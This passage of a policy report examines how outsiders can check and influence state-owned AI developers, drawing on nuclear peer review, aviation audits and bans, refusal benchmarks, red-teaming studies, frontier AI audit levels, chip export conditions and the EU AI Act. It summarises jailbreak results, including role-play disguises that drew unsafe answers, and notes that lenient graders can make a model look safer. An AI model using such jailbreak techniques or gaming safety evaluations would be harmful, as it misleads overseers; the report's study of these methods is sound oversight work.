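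In April 2011, after the Fukushima accident, WANO set up a commission that chose 12 projects for its members. Prozesky reports that the reviews now cover emergency plans as well as accident prevention. The more frequent plant reviews and the compulsory head office reviews also came after the accident.

The Japanese government has controlled TEPCO since 2012. TEPCO set up a reform task force under its president, and a committee of Japanese and foreign experts to monitor the task force. The company's new safety oversight office assessed itself against a WANO guideline and used the results in a head office review, according to an interview published by WANO.

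These reforms did not prevent security failures at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. In one, an employee used a colleague's identity card to get into a control room. In 2021 Japan's nuclear regulator barred TEPCO from operating the plant because of these failures, and the order lasted until December 2023. TEPCO already had outside experts, an internal oversight office and peer reviews, but only the regulator could keep the plant closed.

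### How aviation audits became public

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits national regulators, not airlines. Countries rely on each other's regulators because a pilot who lands in Paris may hold a licence from Pakistan.

The audits began as a voluntary, confidential programme after some governments complained in 1995 that nobody was checking the regulators. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* reports that 67 assessments in two years confirmed a worldwide problem. ICAO made the audits mandatory in 1999 and gave other governments a summary of each, but still released nothing to the public.

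Six major fatal accidents in August and September 2005 changed that. ICAO's council president wrote in an article for the Flight Safety Foundation (2006) that the accidents were a reminder that weaknesses auditors had identified since 1999 "were still present". When the heads of national regulators met in March 2006, six African countries, Panama and Cuba argued against publishing results because it could hurt their airlines or tourism, FlightGlobal reported. They lost the argument, and ICAO set a deadline of 23 March 2008 and said it would name any country that missed it.

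About 70 countries agreed to publication before the meeting ended. The rest had agreed by mid-2008, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), but each country could choose to publish a one-page chart instead of the full report. ICAO says that governments fixed problems faster as the results became more public, but it gives no figures for this and had a reason to defend its own programme.

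ICAO's auditors work through a standard list of questions about a country's laws, inspectors, licensing and enforcement. If they can't find enough evidence that the country complies, they mark the answer "not satisfactory". The country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average country score of 68.67% for 2022 to 2024. Countries scored lowest, at 57.14%, on resolving safety problems they had found. They scored higher on having laws and regulations, which suggests that rules are easier to write than to enforce. Governments can also delay an audit, and ten activities in those three years took place later than planned at the country's request.

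### Bans on airlines

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can publish a country's bad score but can't restrict its airlines' access to foreign markets, as the United States and the European Union (EU) can with their own. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines can't add flights to the United States.

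Since 2006 the EU has kept a public list of airlines that it bans or restricts, and it can list every airline from a country whose regulator is too weak. Each foreign airline also needs a separate authorisation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which can suspend that authorisation.

The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) counts 154 banned airlines in June 2026. Of these, 126 came from 16 countries whose regulators the EU considered inadequate. State-owned airlines are not exempt, and the list included Iraqi Airways and Air Zimbabwe. In a survey for the Commission, only 8% of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline, so a listed airline may lose customers on routes outside Europe too.

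The EU's experts don't accept an airline's own account of its improvements. When state-owned Air Tanzania applied to fly to Europe, EASA found gaps in how it trained crews for emergencies and rejected the application in April 2024. EU officials then asked the airline for the root cause of its most serious failing, and it listed 16 lesser failings instead. Tanzania's regulator said the airline had resolved 11 of 19 findings but gave no evidence, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3137* (2024), which banned the airline that December. By June 2026 the ban covered every airline that Tanzania certified.

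### Pakistan International Airlines

Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) was state-owned when one of its jets crashed in Karachi in May 2020, killing nearly 100 people. A month later, the aviation minister told parliament that many Pakistani pilots had "dubious" licences. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the government had listed 262 pilots under suspicion and that PIA had grounded 107 of its own. The authorities eventually cancelled far fewer licences, but the scandal also raised doubts about the regulator that issued pilots' licences.

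| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2020 | EASA suspends PIA's authorisation for six months, and later extends this |
| January 2022 | EASA keeps the suspension and cites "serious degradation" in the regulator's oversight |
| 27–30 November 2023 | EU experts visit Pakistan and find a critical shortage of flight safety inspectors |
| 31 May 2024 | The European Commission reports on the visit, and the suspension stays in place |
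| 18–19 September 2024 | EU experts review the repairs and make unplanned remote checks |
| 29 November 2024 | EASA lifts the suspension |
| 10 January 2025 | PIA flies to Paris, its first flight to the EU since the suspension |

EASA wanted verifiable evidence that Pakistan's regulator could oversee its airlines and had corrected its own failings, and that the airlines had dealt with every finding against them. It did not consider ICAO's opinion sufficient. According to ch-aviation's *EU retains ban on Pakistani carriers despite ICAO audit*, EASA planned to study the whole ICAO audit and then audit the airline.

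In response, Pakistan hired experienced inspectors from the industry, raised their age limit to 70 and brought in outside trainers. It also built software to track each safety finding until the airline had fixed it, as Pakistan (2025) told ICAO's assembly. The EU's experts confirmed that the regulator had enough flight safety inspectors, a budget to train them, and measures against conflicts of interest between inspectors and airlines. But the new inspectors needed experience, and the regulator still had trouble classifying its findings.

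The ban certainly cost PIA a lot, because European and British routes had been its most profitable. Ahmed (2024), in *PIA gets all clear to resume Europe flights*, puts the loss at about 450 billion rupees, or roughly $1.6 billion. That probably overstates the effect of the ban alone, because the pandemic would have grounded many of the flights anyway. The figure is also two and a half times the value of the deal in which investors took over the airline on 29 June 2026. The Express Tribune's *New era as PIA passes into private hands* (2026) puts that deal at about 180 billion rupees.

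The industry's own audit did not have the same effect. The airlines' trade association, IATA, keeps a register of airlines that have passed its safety audit. In September 2026 PIA's spokesman said the airline had renewed its registration for the 12th time in a row, according to Express News' *pia international aviation safety standard compliance key milestone achieved* (2026). Airlines have generally renewed every two years, so PIA must have stayed on the register while it was barred from Europe. In June 2024 the Commission still said that PIA "fails to demonstrate effective compliance" with safety standards. IATA's auditors examine airlines, not their regulators, which explains part of the difference.

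Airlines on IATA's register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, according to InTravelReport's *IATA 2025 aviation safety report* (2026). But well-run airlines are more likely to apply, so these figures don't show how much the audit helps.

### Peer pressure and lost markets

Nuclear operators have a strong reason to help each other, because an accident at one plant can close others. Germany shut eight reactors within days of Fukushima. Reviewers therefore want their hosts to improve, and the hosts can be frank because they have little to lose from the visit. These reviews work for an operator that wants to be safe but has missed something, but they do much less when managers know about a danger and don't want to pay to remove it, as at TEPCO.

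The threat of losing a market can make an unwilling operator comply with outside review. Pakistan could not avoid review because Pakistan International Airlines needed the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's permission to fly to Paris. Azerbaijan, by contrast, could leave the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative and still get its pipeline loans.

Even so, bans can take a long time to change conduct, and some never do. Iraqi Airways has been on the EU's ban list since 2015. Kyrgyzstan's airlines spent 20 years on it before the EU removed them in June 2026. The Kyrgyz regulator had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). Meanwhile, a ban keeps unsafe aircraft out of Europe but doesn't protect passengers who fly the same airline at home.

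### Where AI is different

ICAO's auditors can ask every country the same questions because governments have agreed on detailed technical standards. AI has no comparable standards. Even G42's safety framework attaches no test scores to its thresholds. Without an agreed standard, a government that banned TII's models as unsafe would struggle to prove it wasn't just protecting its own developers.

Aviation and nuclear accidents are also hard to hide. People in Karachi could see that a plane had crashed, and a Swedish power station detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet government admitted to the accident. But if a criminal plans an attack with a model downloaded from a state-owned developer, investigators may never learn which model it was, and the developer could keep a clean record because nobody traced the harm back to it. A border check would not keep the model out, since anyone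 with a copy can share it.

Reactors and aircraft change slowly enough for reviewers to keep up. The jet that crashed in Karachi was an Airbus A320, a type that airlines have flown since 1988. A nuclear plant is much the same when WANO returns after four years, but an AI developer might release several generations of models in that time. EASA took more than four years to clear PIA. A report on a particular AI model would be useless after that long.

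Reviews of a developer's organisation would stay useful for longer than reviews of its models. Pakistan's regulator had too few inspectors and had to guard against conflicts of interest among them, and outside reviewers could look for the same problems in a developer's safety team. Proposals to audit AI developers would still have to address the lack of standards, because even a well-staffed safety team needs to know which results should stop a release.

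## What can outsiders check for themselves?

Anyone can download the weights of TII's Falcon models and test them without TII's permission. Outsiders can also question a developer's chatbot, read its technical reports and study satellite images of its data centres. They need the developer's consent to see internal test results or interview staff. In general, it is much easier to find out what a model does than how its developer made decisions about it.

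### Testing models that anyone can download

In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) tested seven downloadable models, including ones from TII, HUMAIN and G42. They collected 8,270 harmful requests in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and sorted most of them into 11 kinds of harm. A grading program, Qwen3Guard, judged the answers. The table counts answers labelled "unsafe" or "controversial" as unsafe.

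| Model | Developer | Unsafe answers, average over 11 kinds of harm | Unsafe answers about weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon H1R | TII, Abu Dhabi | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| ALLaM 2 | HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | 7.4% | 19.5% |
| Fanar 2 | Qatar Computing Research Institute | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Karnak 1 | Applied Innovation Center, Egypt | 21.5% | 42.9% |
| Jais 2 | G42 and MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | 26.1% | 32.0% |

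ALLaM 2 did fairly well on average, but it gave unsafe answers to about 45 of the 231 requests about weapons. Qwen 3.8, from the private company Alibaba, did better than all five, with an average unsafe-answer rate of 1.3%. Alibaba also makes the grading program, but Qwen's rate was also low with a grader from Meta.

The choice of grader can greatly change the result. Qwen3Guard flagged 24.3% of all Jais 2's answers as unsafe, while another program, PolyGuard, flagged 8.8%. To see which to trust, Abdelnasser and colleagues had people label 1,440 answers from three of the models. Qwen3Guard flagged 89% of the answers that people considered unsafe, while PolyGuard flagged under 7%. A developer could therefore make its model look much safer by choosing a lenient grader.

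People who try to break a model's safeguards get less safe answers from it. In *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026) had experts attack seven models from 2025 or earlier and record the prompts that worked best. An early version of the state-owned ALLaM did about as well as the private models, and none did well. Human graders judged 58% of ALLaM's answers to be safe, compared with 68% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the experts disguised a request as a story or role-play, 70% of ALLaM's answers were unsafe.

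Both research teams had ties to Saudi Arabia. One author of the first study works at a Saudi university, and M Saiful Bari, who worked on the second, was first author of the paper that introduced ALLaM. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the scores, and other researchers can check them by testing the same weights.

Both studies tested refusals, not dangerous capabilities. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also test for dangerous capabilities by training the model to stop refusing and then measuring how accurately it answers.

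Testing a small model is cheap. The full SalamahBench test repeats each request in five dialects and requires 49,620 answers and 148,860 grading decisions per model, but a single good chip can run a model the size of ALLaM 2. The largest model in MBZUAI's new family, described in the technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026), takes up 758 gigabytes and needs a server with several high-end chips. Expert attackers and human graders usually cost more than the computing.

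### Testing through public interfaces

Developers often put filters around a model, but people who download the weights don't get those filters. To test the whole product, outsiders have to use the developer's app or its API, which lets other programs send questions to the model.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Sber's GigaChat refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. Many of its refusals used exactly the same words, which suggests that a separate filter had replaced the model's answer. They tested a 2024 version, so GigaChat may behave differently now.

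This is evidence of censorship rather than danger, but it matters for safety scores because a test that rewards refusals can give a model credit for refusing to discuss its owner. To distinguish censorship from refusals made for safety, testers need to include harmless questions about the government.

Tests like this cost little, since many chatbots are free and API access is usually cheap. But the developer controls the service. It can require a local phone number or block an account that sends suspicious questions. It can also change the model overnight, so a good result might not apply a week later.

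### Reading technical reports

*K2-Think* (2025), MBZUAI's first report on its K2 Think model, reported near-perfect scores for refusing harmful requests on four of seven tests, and strong results in mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich then compared the mathematics questions with the model's public training data. They found about half the questions from one test in the data, so the model could have learned the answers in advance. They could check this only because MBZUAI had disclosed the training data.

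MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) describes how the developers removed test questions from the training data for the next version. Readers can also check the announcement's text against its tables. One table lists the risk for privacy and physical safety as "Critical", with a safety rate of 83%, while the text describes the model's performance there as satisfactory. MBZUAI released the model despite the "Critical" rating.

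An overall score can also hide a change for the worse. The largest K2-Horizon model and an earlier MBZUAI model, K2-V2, both scored 0.901 out of 1 for safety in conversation. But the new model scored lower than K2-V2 on resisting tricks that get round its safeguards (0.918, down from 0.967). Its overall score didn't fall because it refused fewer harmless requests. MBZUAI acknowledges this trade-off in *K2-Horizon* and warns that its scores are probably optimistic, because no attacker adapted to the model's answers.

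Outsiders can also check how developers define a safe answer. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that an Arabic safety test, which two of the paper's authors had helped create, labelled many harmless answers unsafe. The developers therefore rewrote one of the test's grading questions. An answer now passes if the model refuses, or if it gives a "politically correct response that does not attack any of the parties". The original test may well have been too strict, but an accurate answer that criticised a government might fail under the new wording.

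*GigaChat Family* (2025) reports that Sber's best models scored at or near the top for harmlessness on a Russian test. The test measures whether a model can recognise harmless behaviour, and a model that does this well can still write harmful answers.

Developers can report much better results than outsiders find. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that the Jais 3 models refuse more than 92% of harmful requests in an Arabic test called AraSafe, 3 to 5 percentage points more than Jais 2. This implies Jais 2 refused at least 87%. In SalamahBench, which takes some of its requests from AraSafe, Jais 2 refused only 64.5%. Both figures may be right because the two sets of requests differ, but outsiders who read only the developer's report would have thought Jais 2 was more cautious than its SalamahBench result suggests.

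### Accounts, contracts and power supplies

Financial documents reveal more about ownership and money than about safety. Audited accounts can show how much a developer spends on research, what it buys from other companies with the same owner, and which lawsuits might cost it money. They rarely show how much it spends on safety testing.

A bond prospectus deserves more trust than a voluntary report, because investors can often sue if it misleads them. PIF sells bonds, so its prospectuses are a good place to look for loans or guarantees to HUMAIN. But like PIF's credit rating, they help investors judge whether PIF will repay its debts and don't assess AI safety.

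Procurement records can show which ministries and hospitals use a model, and sometimes which tests the supplier had to pass. Foreign customers may publish more of these records than the developer's own government does. They are all free or cheap, but finding the useful lines takes time and often requires someone who reads Arabic, Russian or Chinese.

Satellite images can show roughly how much computing power a developer could have. Analysts look at a data centre's cooling equipment and power lines to estimate how much electricity it can use. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site that can use 100 megawatts can run 50,000 chips.

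That is a lot more than a developer needs to train a model like the largest K2-Horizon. This model uses 23.6 billion parameters at a time, and MBZUAI first trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 50,000 chips perform 2 × 10¹⁹ and could in principle finish the training in about 30 hours. Satellite images could therefore show that a government was able to train such a model, but not whether it had done so.

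Hourly electricity data might reveal a longer training run, because training tends to use power more steadily than serving customers does. But in the Gulf, the government that owns the developer usually owns the electricity company too. Commercial satellite images are easier to get and typically cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

### Audits with the developer's consent

Outsiders need to see a developer's records to learn whether it follows its own rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence to place in an audit, with higher levels requiring more access.

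| Level | What the auditor can see | Time and rough cost | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Several versions of one system, with filters switched off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2: moderate | More of the system's workings; samples of training and test logs; incident records; staff in several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Careless testing, selective reporting and broken release rules in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; secret models; sophisticated fraud |
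| AAL-3: high | All models, relevant staff and safety-related messages | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
| AAL-4: very high | Also records that nobody can alter unnoticed, tests of the chips, and surprise inspections by several teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

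Only AAL-1 was clearly achievable when the proposal came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought the top two levels might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

One definition, looser than most, counts a model as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best. MBZUAI may already meet it. In MBZUAI's own tests, its largest K2-Horizon model beat one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in 2026, at using software tools.

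Even AAL-1 would cost at least $300,000, 12 times as much as the $25,000 check the EITI planned for Azerbaijan's state companies. HUMAIN could easily afford that, but a university laboratory might not be able to.

### Can an auditor stay independent of a state?

An auditor risks more by criticising a state-owned developer than a private one. Besides losing the client, it could lose its licence, its employees' visas and its other clients in the country, because the same government has power over all of them. In February 2025, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) barred the accounting firm PwC from new consulting work for about a year, though PwC's audits continued. There is no public evidence that an audit finding caused the dispute, but the ban showed every firm working in Saudi Arabia how much business PIF could take away.

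Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the developer should pay for the audit. For HUMAIN, the rule would also have to bar all Saudi ministries and state companies from paying. Foreign customers or an international fund could pay instead, and the auditor should have little other business in Saudi Arabia.

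Suitable auditors may be hard to find. METR and SaferAI, for example, have the right expertise, but they helped G42 write its safety framework, so they would partly be checking their own work.

The proposal also relies on governments, which is a problem when the government owns the developer. AAL-4 would probably need a government to enforce the rules and provide access to national security information. Auditors would send their full reports to the developer's board and sometimes to regulators, while the public might see only a summary. At G42, the full report would go to a board that Abu Dhabi's Deputy Ruler chairs. A foreign regulator or an international body would have to receive it too.

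Secrecy laws limit what even an honest auditor can see or report. Privacy law can prevent an auditor from seeing training data, export controls can stop foreigners from seeing technical information, and a government can classify test results as state secrets. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst if a developer refuses access without a good reason, but a state that owns the developer can pass a law that justifies the refusal.

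Before it starts, an auditor can reduce this problem by publishing a list of what it plans to examine. If the final report covers eight of ten items, readers can see which two are missing, even if the law forbids the auditor from explaining why.

### What remains hidden

No method available today reliably reaches the following:

- **Unreleased models.** Outsiders can't download them, and an AAL-2 auditor can miss one that the developer doesn't mention.
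- **Internal use.** A ministry could run a version without the public filters. An audit of the public version might be accurate and still say nothing about the more dangerous one.
- **Military versions.** An army can adapt a model in secret, and auditors would need security clearances from the same government to see the result.
- **Decisions to override safety staff.** An AAL-2 auditor can read release records and interview employees, but a minister's phone call may leave no record. Foreign engineers whose right to stay depends on their employer have good reason not to mention it.

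AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits are meant to cover most of these, but they would require a government to give foreigners access to some of its most sensitive work. Until a government does, outsiders will mostly learn about such things from leaks.

### Checking one claim

G42's framework lets the company publish a model's weights only if the model needs no protection against theft. Whenever G42 publishes a model, such as Jais 2, it therefore implies that the model would not enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon.

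| Access | Evidence that would support the claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | A test report for this model, with the method and a result below a stated limit | A report of a worrying result |
| Public interface | Very little, since a filter may be blocking the answers | Accurate help with a dangerous step |
| Downloaded weights | Beginners using the model, with its refusals trained away, do no better than beginners using only a search engine | They do much better |
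| AAL-1 | Specialists' private tests find no dangerous ability | The tests find one |
| AAL-2 | Logs show that G42 tested this version before release, and the auditor gets the same results | G42 never ran the test, or released the model despite the result |
| AAL-3 | A search of all relevant records finds no worse result | Messages show that managers hid one |
| AAL-4 | Protected records show that nobody deleted a test | The records show a deletion |

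SalamahBench has already tested Jais 2's weights, and the model gave unsafe answers to 32% of the requests about weapons of mass destruction. That doesn't disprove the claim, because the answers could have been too vague or inaccurate to help anyone. The experiment with beginners would be much better evidence, and researchers could run it safely with harmless tasks that need similar skills.

Even if none of 50 beginners succeeded in the experiment, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%. G42 could also dispute a bad result, because it has not said how much help would count as crossing the threshold.

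Because the weights of Jais 2 are public, outsiders can test whether the model is dangerous without asking G42. They need an audit to find out whether G42 knew the answer before it published the weights. An AAL-1 audit now would add little to what outsiders can already do, and G42 would need at least AAL-2 to show that it had followed its framework. For G42's next model, even an AAL-1 audit would be valuable if it took place before release, while G42 could still decide to keep the weights private.

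## What can outsiders do to change a state-owned developer's conduct?

Nobody outside Abu Dhabi can order G42 to let auditors in before it releases its next model. But G42 wants American chips, foreign customers and foreign engineers, and the outsiders who supply them can make access depend on meeting stated requirements. This is called conditionality. The US government has used it on G42 with some success, although nearly all of its known conditions are about China rather than testing models.

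### How G42 gave up its Chinese equipment

G42 used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology firms. In early 2024 a US House committee found that G42 had "extensive ties" to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). To calm American worries, G42 promised to remove the Huawei hardware and sold its Chinese shares.

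Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. The White House liked the deal because it displaced Huawei (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*).

Microsoft and G42 also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", though no government is a party to it. Microsoft (2024) announced it as a binding agreement between the two companies, backed by assurances to both governments. Microsoft later wrote that the companies had consulted ministries in both countries and members of Congress from both parties. The agreement covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, "responsible AI" and checks on customers. The companies have not published the text, so outsiders can't tell whether "responsible AI" includes any test for dangerous capabilities.

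The best public account of the terms of Microsoft's agreement with G42 comes from a Reuters interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology and can't let Chinese firms use it to train models. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft could then seize G42's assets in many countries without going through a UAE court.

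In September 2024 the US government approved chip exports to a data centre that Microsoft runs in the UAE. Axios' sources said that Microsoft had to keep out anyone working for an organisation based in China, along with people from other countries under American arms embargoes, and that nobody could use the chips to train models for them. Microsoft says it brought in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips under its first licences, and in September 2025 it got permission for another 60,400.

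American pressure made G42 change suppliers, which none of the voluntary codes for funds or state companies had tried to do. It had less effect on G42's Chinese investments. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, took over the shares, which kept them under his control. No inspection report on the Huawei equipment is public.

The deal may have helped safety too. G42 signed the Seoul commitments a month after Microsoft's investment and published its safety framework nine months later. But the timing is the only public evidence of a connection, and G42 had other reasons to appear alongside the leading American developers.

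### Conditions on American chips

The US Commerce Department can block sales of advanced American chips, which nearly all state-owned developers outside China use. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but doesn't list them.

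The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this a "vague mandate" and asks the department to publish the requirements. The request is mainly for the benefit of investors, but publication would also let outsiders see whether the reports cover anything besides the chips. The memo estimates that a gigawatt of computing needs about 500,000 chips, so each company's allowance was 7% of that. Both companies will need many more approvals, so the United States will have repeated chances to change its terms.

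The terms can be intrusive. At KAUST, a Saudi university with a large supercomputer, security is overseen by Alvarez & Marsal, an outside consultant approved by the Commerce Department. The firm's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) argues that such arrangements should become standard, and acknowledges that the firm would profit if they did. Still, KAUST shows that a Saudi institution will accept a foreign-approved monitor if it needs one to get chips. Alvarez & Marsal warns that KAUST and G42 had unusual advantages, including support from heads of state and individually negotiated licences.

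The consultant at KAUST checks security, which matches the US government's main worry. Alvarez & Marsal cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had moved the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025.

In July 2026 the United States replaced most of its licensing of G42 with a deadline. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the new rule:

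- G42 and its cloud company, Core42, can receive advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027.
- If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep this status. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide such requests, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.
- UAE government agencies can receive the chips without a licence and without a deadline.
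- Other state-owned companies, and organisations that live on government grants or contracts, still need a licence or their own approval.

The rule doesn't define a "U.S. company", and it contains no terms on model safety. It also leaves unclear whether TII, a research institute owned by the emirate of Abu Dhabi, counts as a government agency or a grantee. The United States has given up most of its power to bargain with TII over chips if TII counts as an agency, but not if it counts as a grantee.

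Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has defended the decision as good for AI security. G42 has also announced a plan to track where its American chips are, who controls them and what they are used for. This would help detect smuggling or an unapproved customer, but it would not show whether G42 had tested a model before publishing the weights.

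| Condition | Type | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people from China and other embargoed countries out of Microsoft's data centre, and don't train models for them | Security | No; known from Axios' unnamed sources |
| Remove Huawei equipment from G42 | Security | The promise is public, but no inspection report is |
| Meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (G42 and HUMAIN, November 2025) | Security; the subject of the reports is unknown | Only that phrase |
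| Become a "U.S. company" or apply again by April 2027 (G42) | Ownership | Yes |
| Follow "responsible AI" standards (G42's agreement with Microsoft) | Possibly safety | Only the heading |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities, or report AI incidents | Safety | No public condition of this kind |

The April deadline could change G42 more than any of the security terms. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held early talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. If the sale goes ahead, Royal Group will presumably lose its majority, and G42 may no longer be a state-owned developer. American courts and shareholders would have more power over it, but Abu Dhabi would still regulate it, host it and be one of its largest customers.

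The Commerce Department could probably add safety tests to its chip export licences, because a model that helps someone build a biological weapon is a matter of national security. But it would have to choose to do so, and such conditions reflect the priorities of one government, which can drop them as quickly as it imposed them.

### The European market

The EU's AI Act covers model safety and applies to any organisation that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the organisation is based. It exempts research and purely military and national security uses, but it has no exemption for state ownership as such.

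Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Most must also keep technical documents for regulators, though providers of models with public weights are largely exempt. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, even if the weights are public. They must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks they find, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

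The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The main training run of MBZUAI's largest K2-Horizon model took about 2.1 × 10²⁴, roughly a fifth of that, so the heavier duties probably don't apply to it yet unless the Commission designates it anyway.

HUMAIN could cross the line quickly. If each of the 35,000 chips in its November 2025 allowance performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching the threshold would take

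10²⁵ ÷ (35,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 714,000 seconds,

or about eight days.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a provider to withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters for a government institute such as TII, which may have little turnover. There seems to be no public case against a state-owned developer so far.

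Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral were among the first to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The first list of signatories didn't include G42, TII, MBZUAI, HUMAIN, Sber, China Telecom or Shanghai AI Laboratory, and none of them seems to have joined since. The list did include Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company that has trained a small Italian-language model. Fastweb's parent company, Swisscom, is 51% owned by the Swiss government, so state ownership doesn't prevent a company from signing.

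A developer can avoid the EU's AI Act by clearly excluding the EU in its model's licence. A European company that builds the model into a product would then take on the provider's duties. This protects the company's customers but doesn't require the developer to test anything. A withdrawal order also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The EU has more power over a state company that wants to own something in Europe. In 2024 the Emirati telecoms group e& wanted to buy most of PPF Telecom, which had networks in central and eastern Europe. The UAE had exempted e& from its ordinary bankruptcy law, which amounted to an unlimited state guarantee. The Commission investigated this under its rules on foreign subsidies and approved the purchase only after e& agreed to give up the exemption, which hardened the company's soft budget constraint. As with the EU's airline bans, this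 worked because the company wanted something only the EU could give it.

### Stock exchange listings

Investors can make a state-owned company publish information its owner would prefer to keep private. For decades, Saudi Aramco published almost nothing about its finances. Then it sold bonds to international investors in April 2019, and the prospectus revealed a profit of $111 billion for the previous year, more than any other company had made. It also put the capacity of Ghawar, the largest Saudi oil field, at 3.8 million barrels a day, well below what many analysts had assumed.

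In its share prospectus that November, Aramco warned investors that the Saudi government decides how much oil the kingdom produces and could direct the company to take on projects for reasons other than profit. A similar warning from a state-owned AI developer would help outsiders by describing the owner's power to override the managers.

The Saudi government had considered listing Aramco in New York or London as well as Riyadh. Khalid al-Falih, then energy minister, said publicly that lawsuits were a big concern in the United States, where a 2016 law had made it easier for the families of 9/11 victims to sue Saudi Arabia. Aramco listed only in Riyadh, in December 2019. It evidently didn't need New York to find buyers, since it raised $25.6 billion for 1.5% of its shares.

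HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, aims to list the company in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, Hancock reports. HUMAIN is under some pressure to do so, because PIF has told its companies to rely less on state money. A New York listing would probably force HUMAIN to publish:

- audited accounts, from an auditor that American inspectors can examine;
- its main shareholders, and any special rights that they hold;
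- loans, guarantees and contracts between HUMAIN and the Saudi state or its companies;
- important lawsuits and government investigations;
- the risks that could seriously hurt the business.

These would be risks to investors, though, so HUMAIN might be able to withhold a worrying test result for a free model that earned nothing. Listing only in Riyadh would weaken all of this, because HUMAIN's market regulator would be part of the government that owns it.

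Corruption at a state-controlled company can go undetected for years even when its shares trade in the United States. Shares in Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, had traded in New York since 2000, and the company filed detailed annual reports there. From about 2004 to 2012, construction companies overcharged Petrobras and shared the money with politicians and Petrobras executives. Petrobras told American investors in these reports that its financial controls were effective. Police uncovered the scheme in 2014 while investigating money launderers who used a petrol station in Brasília.

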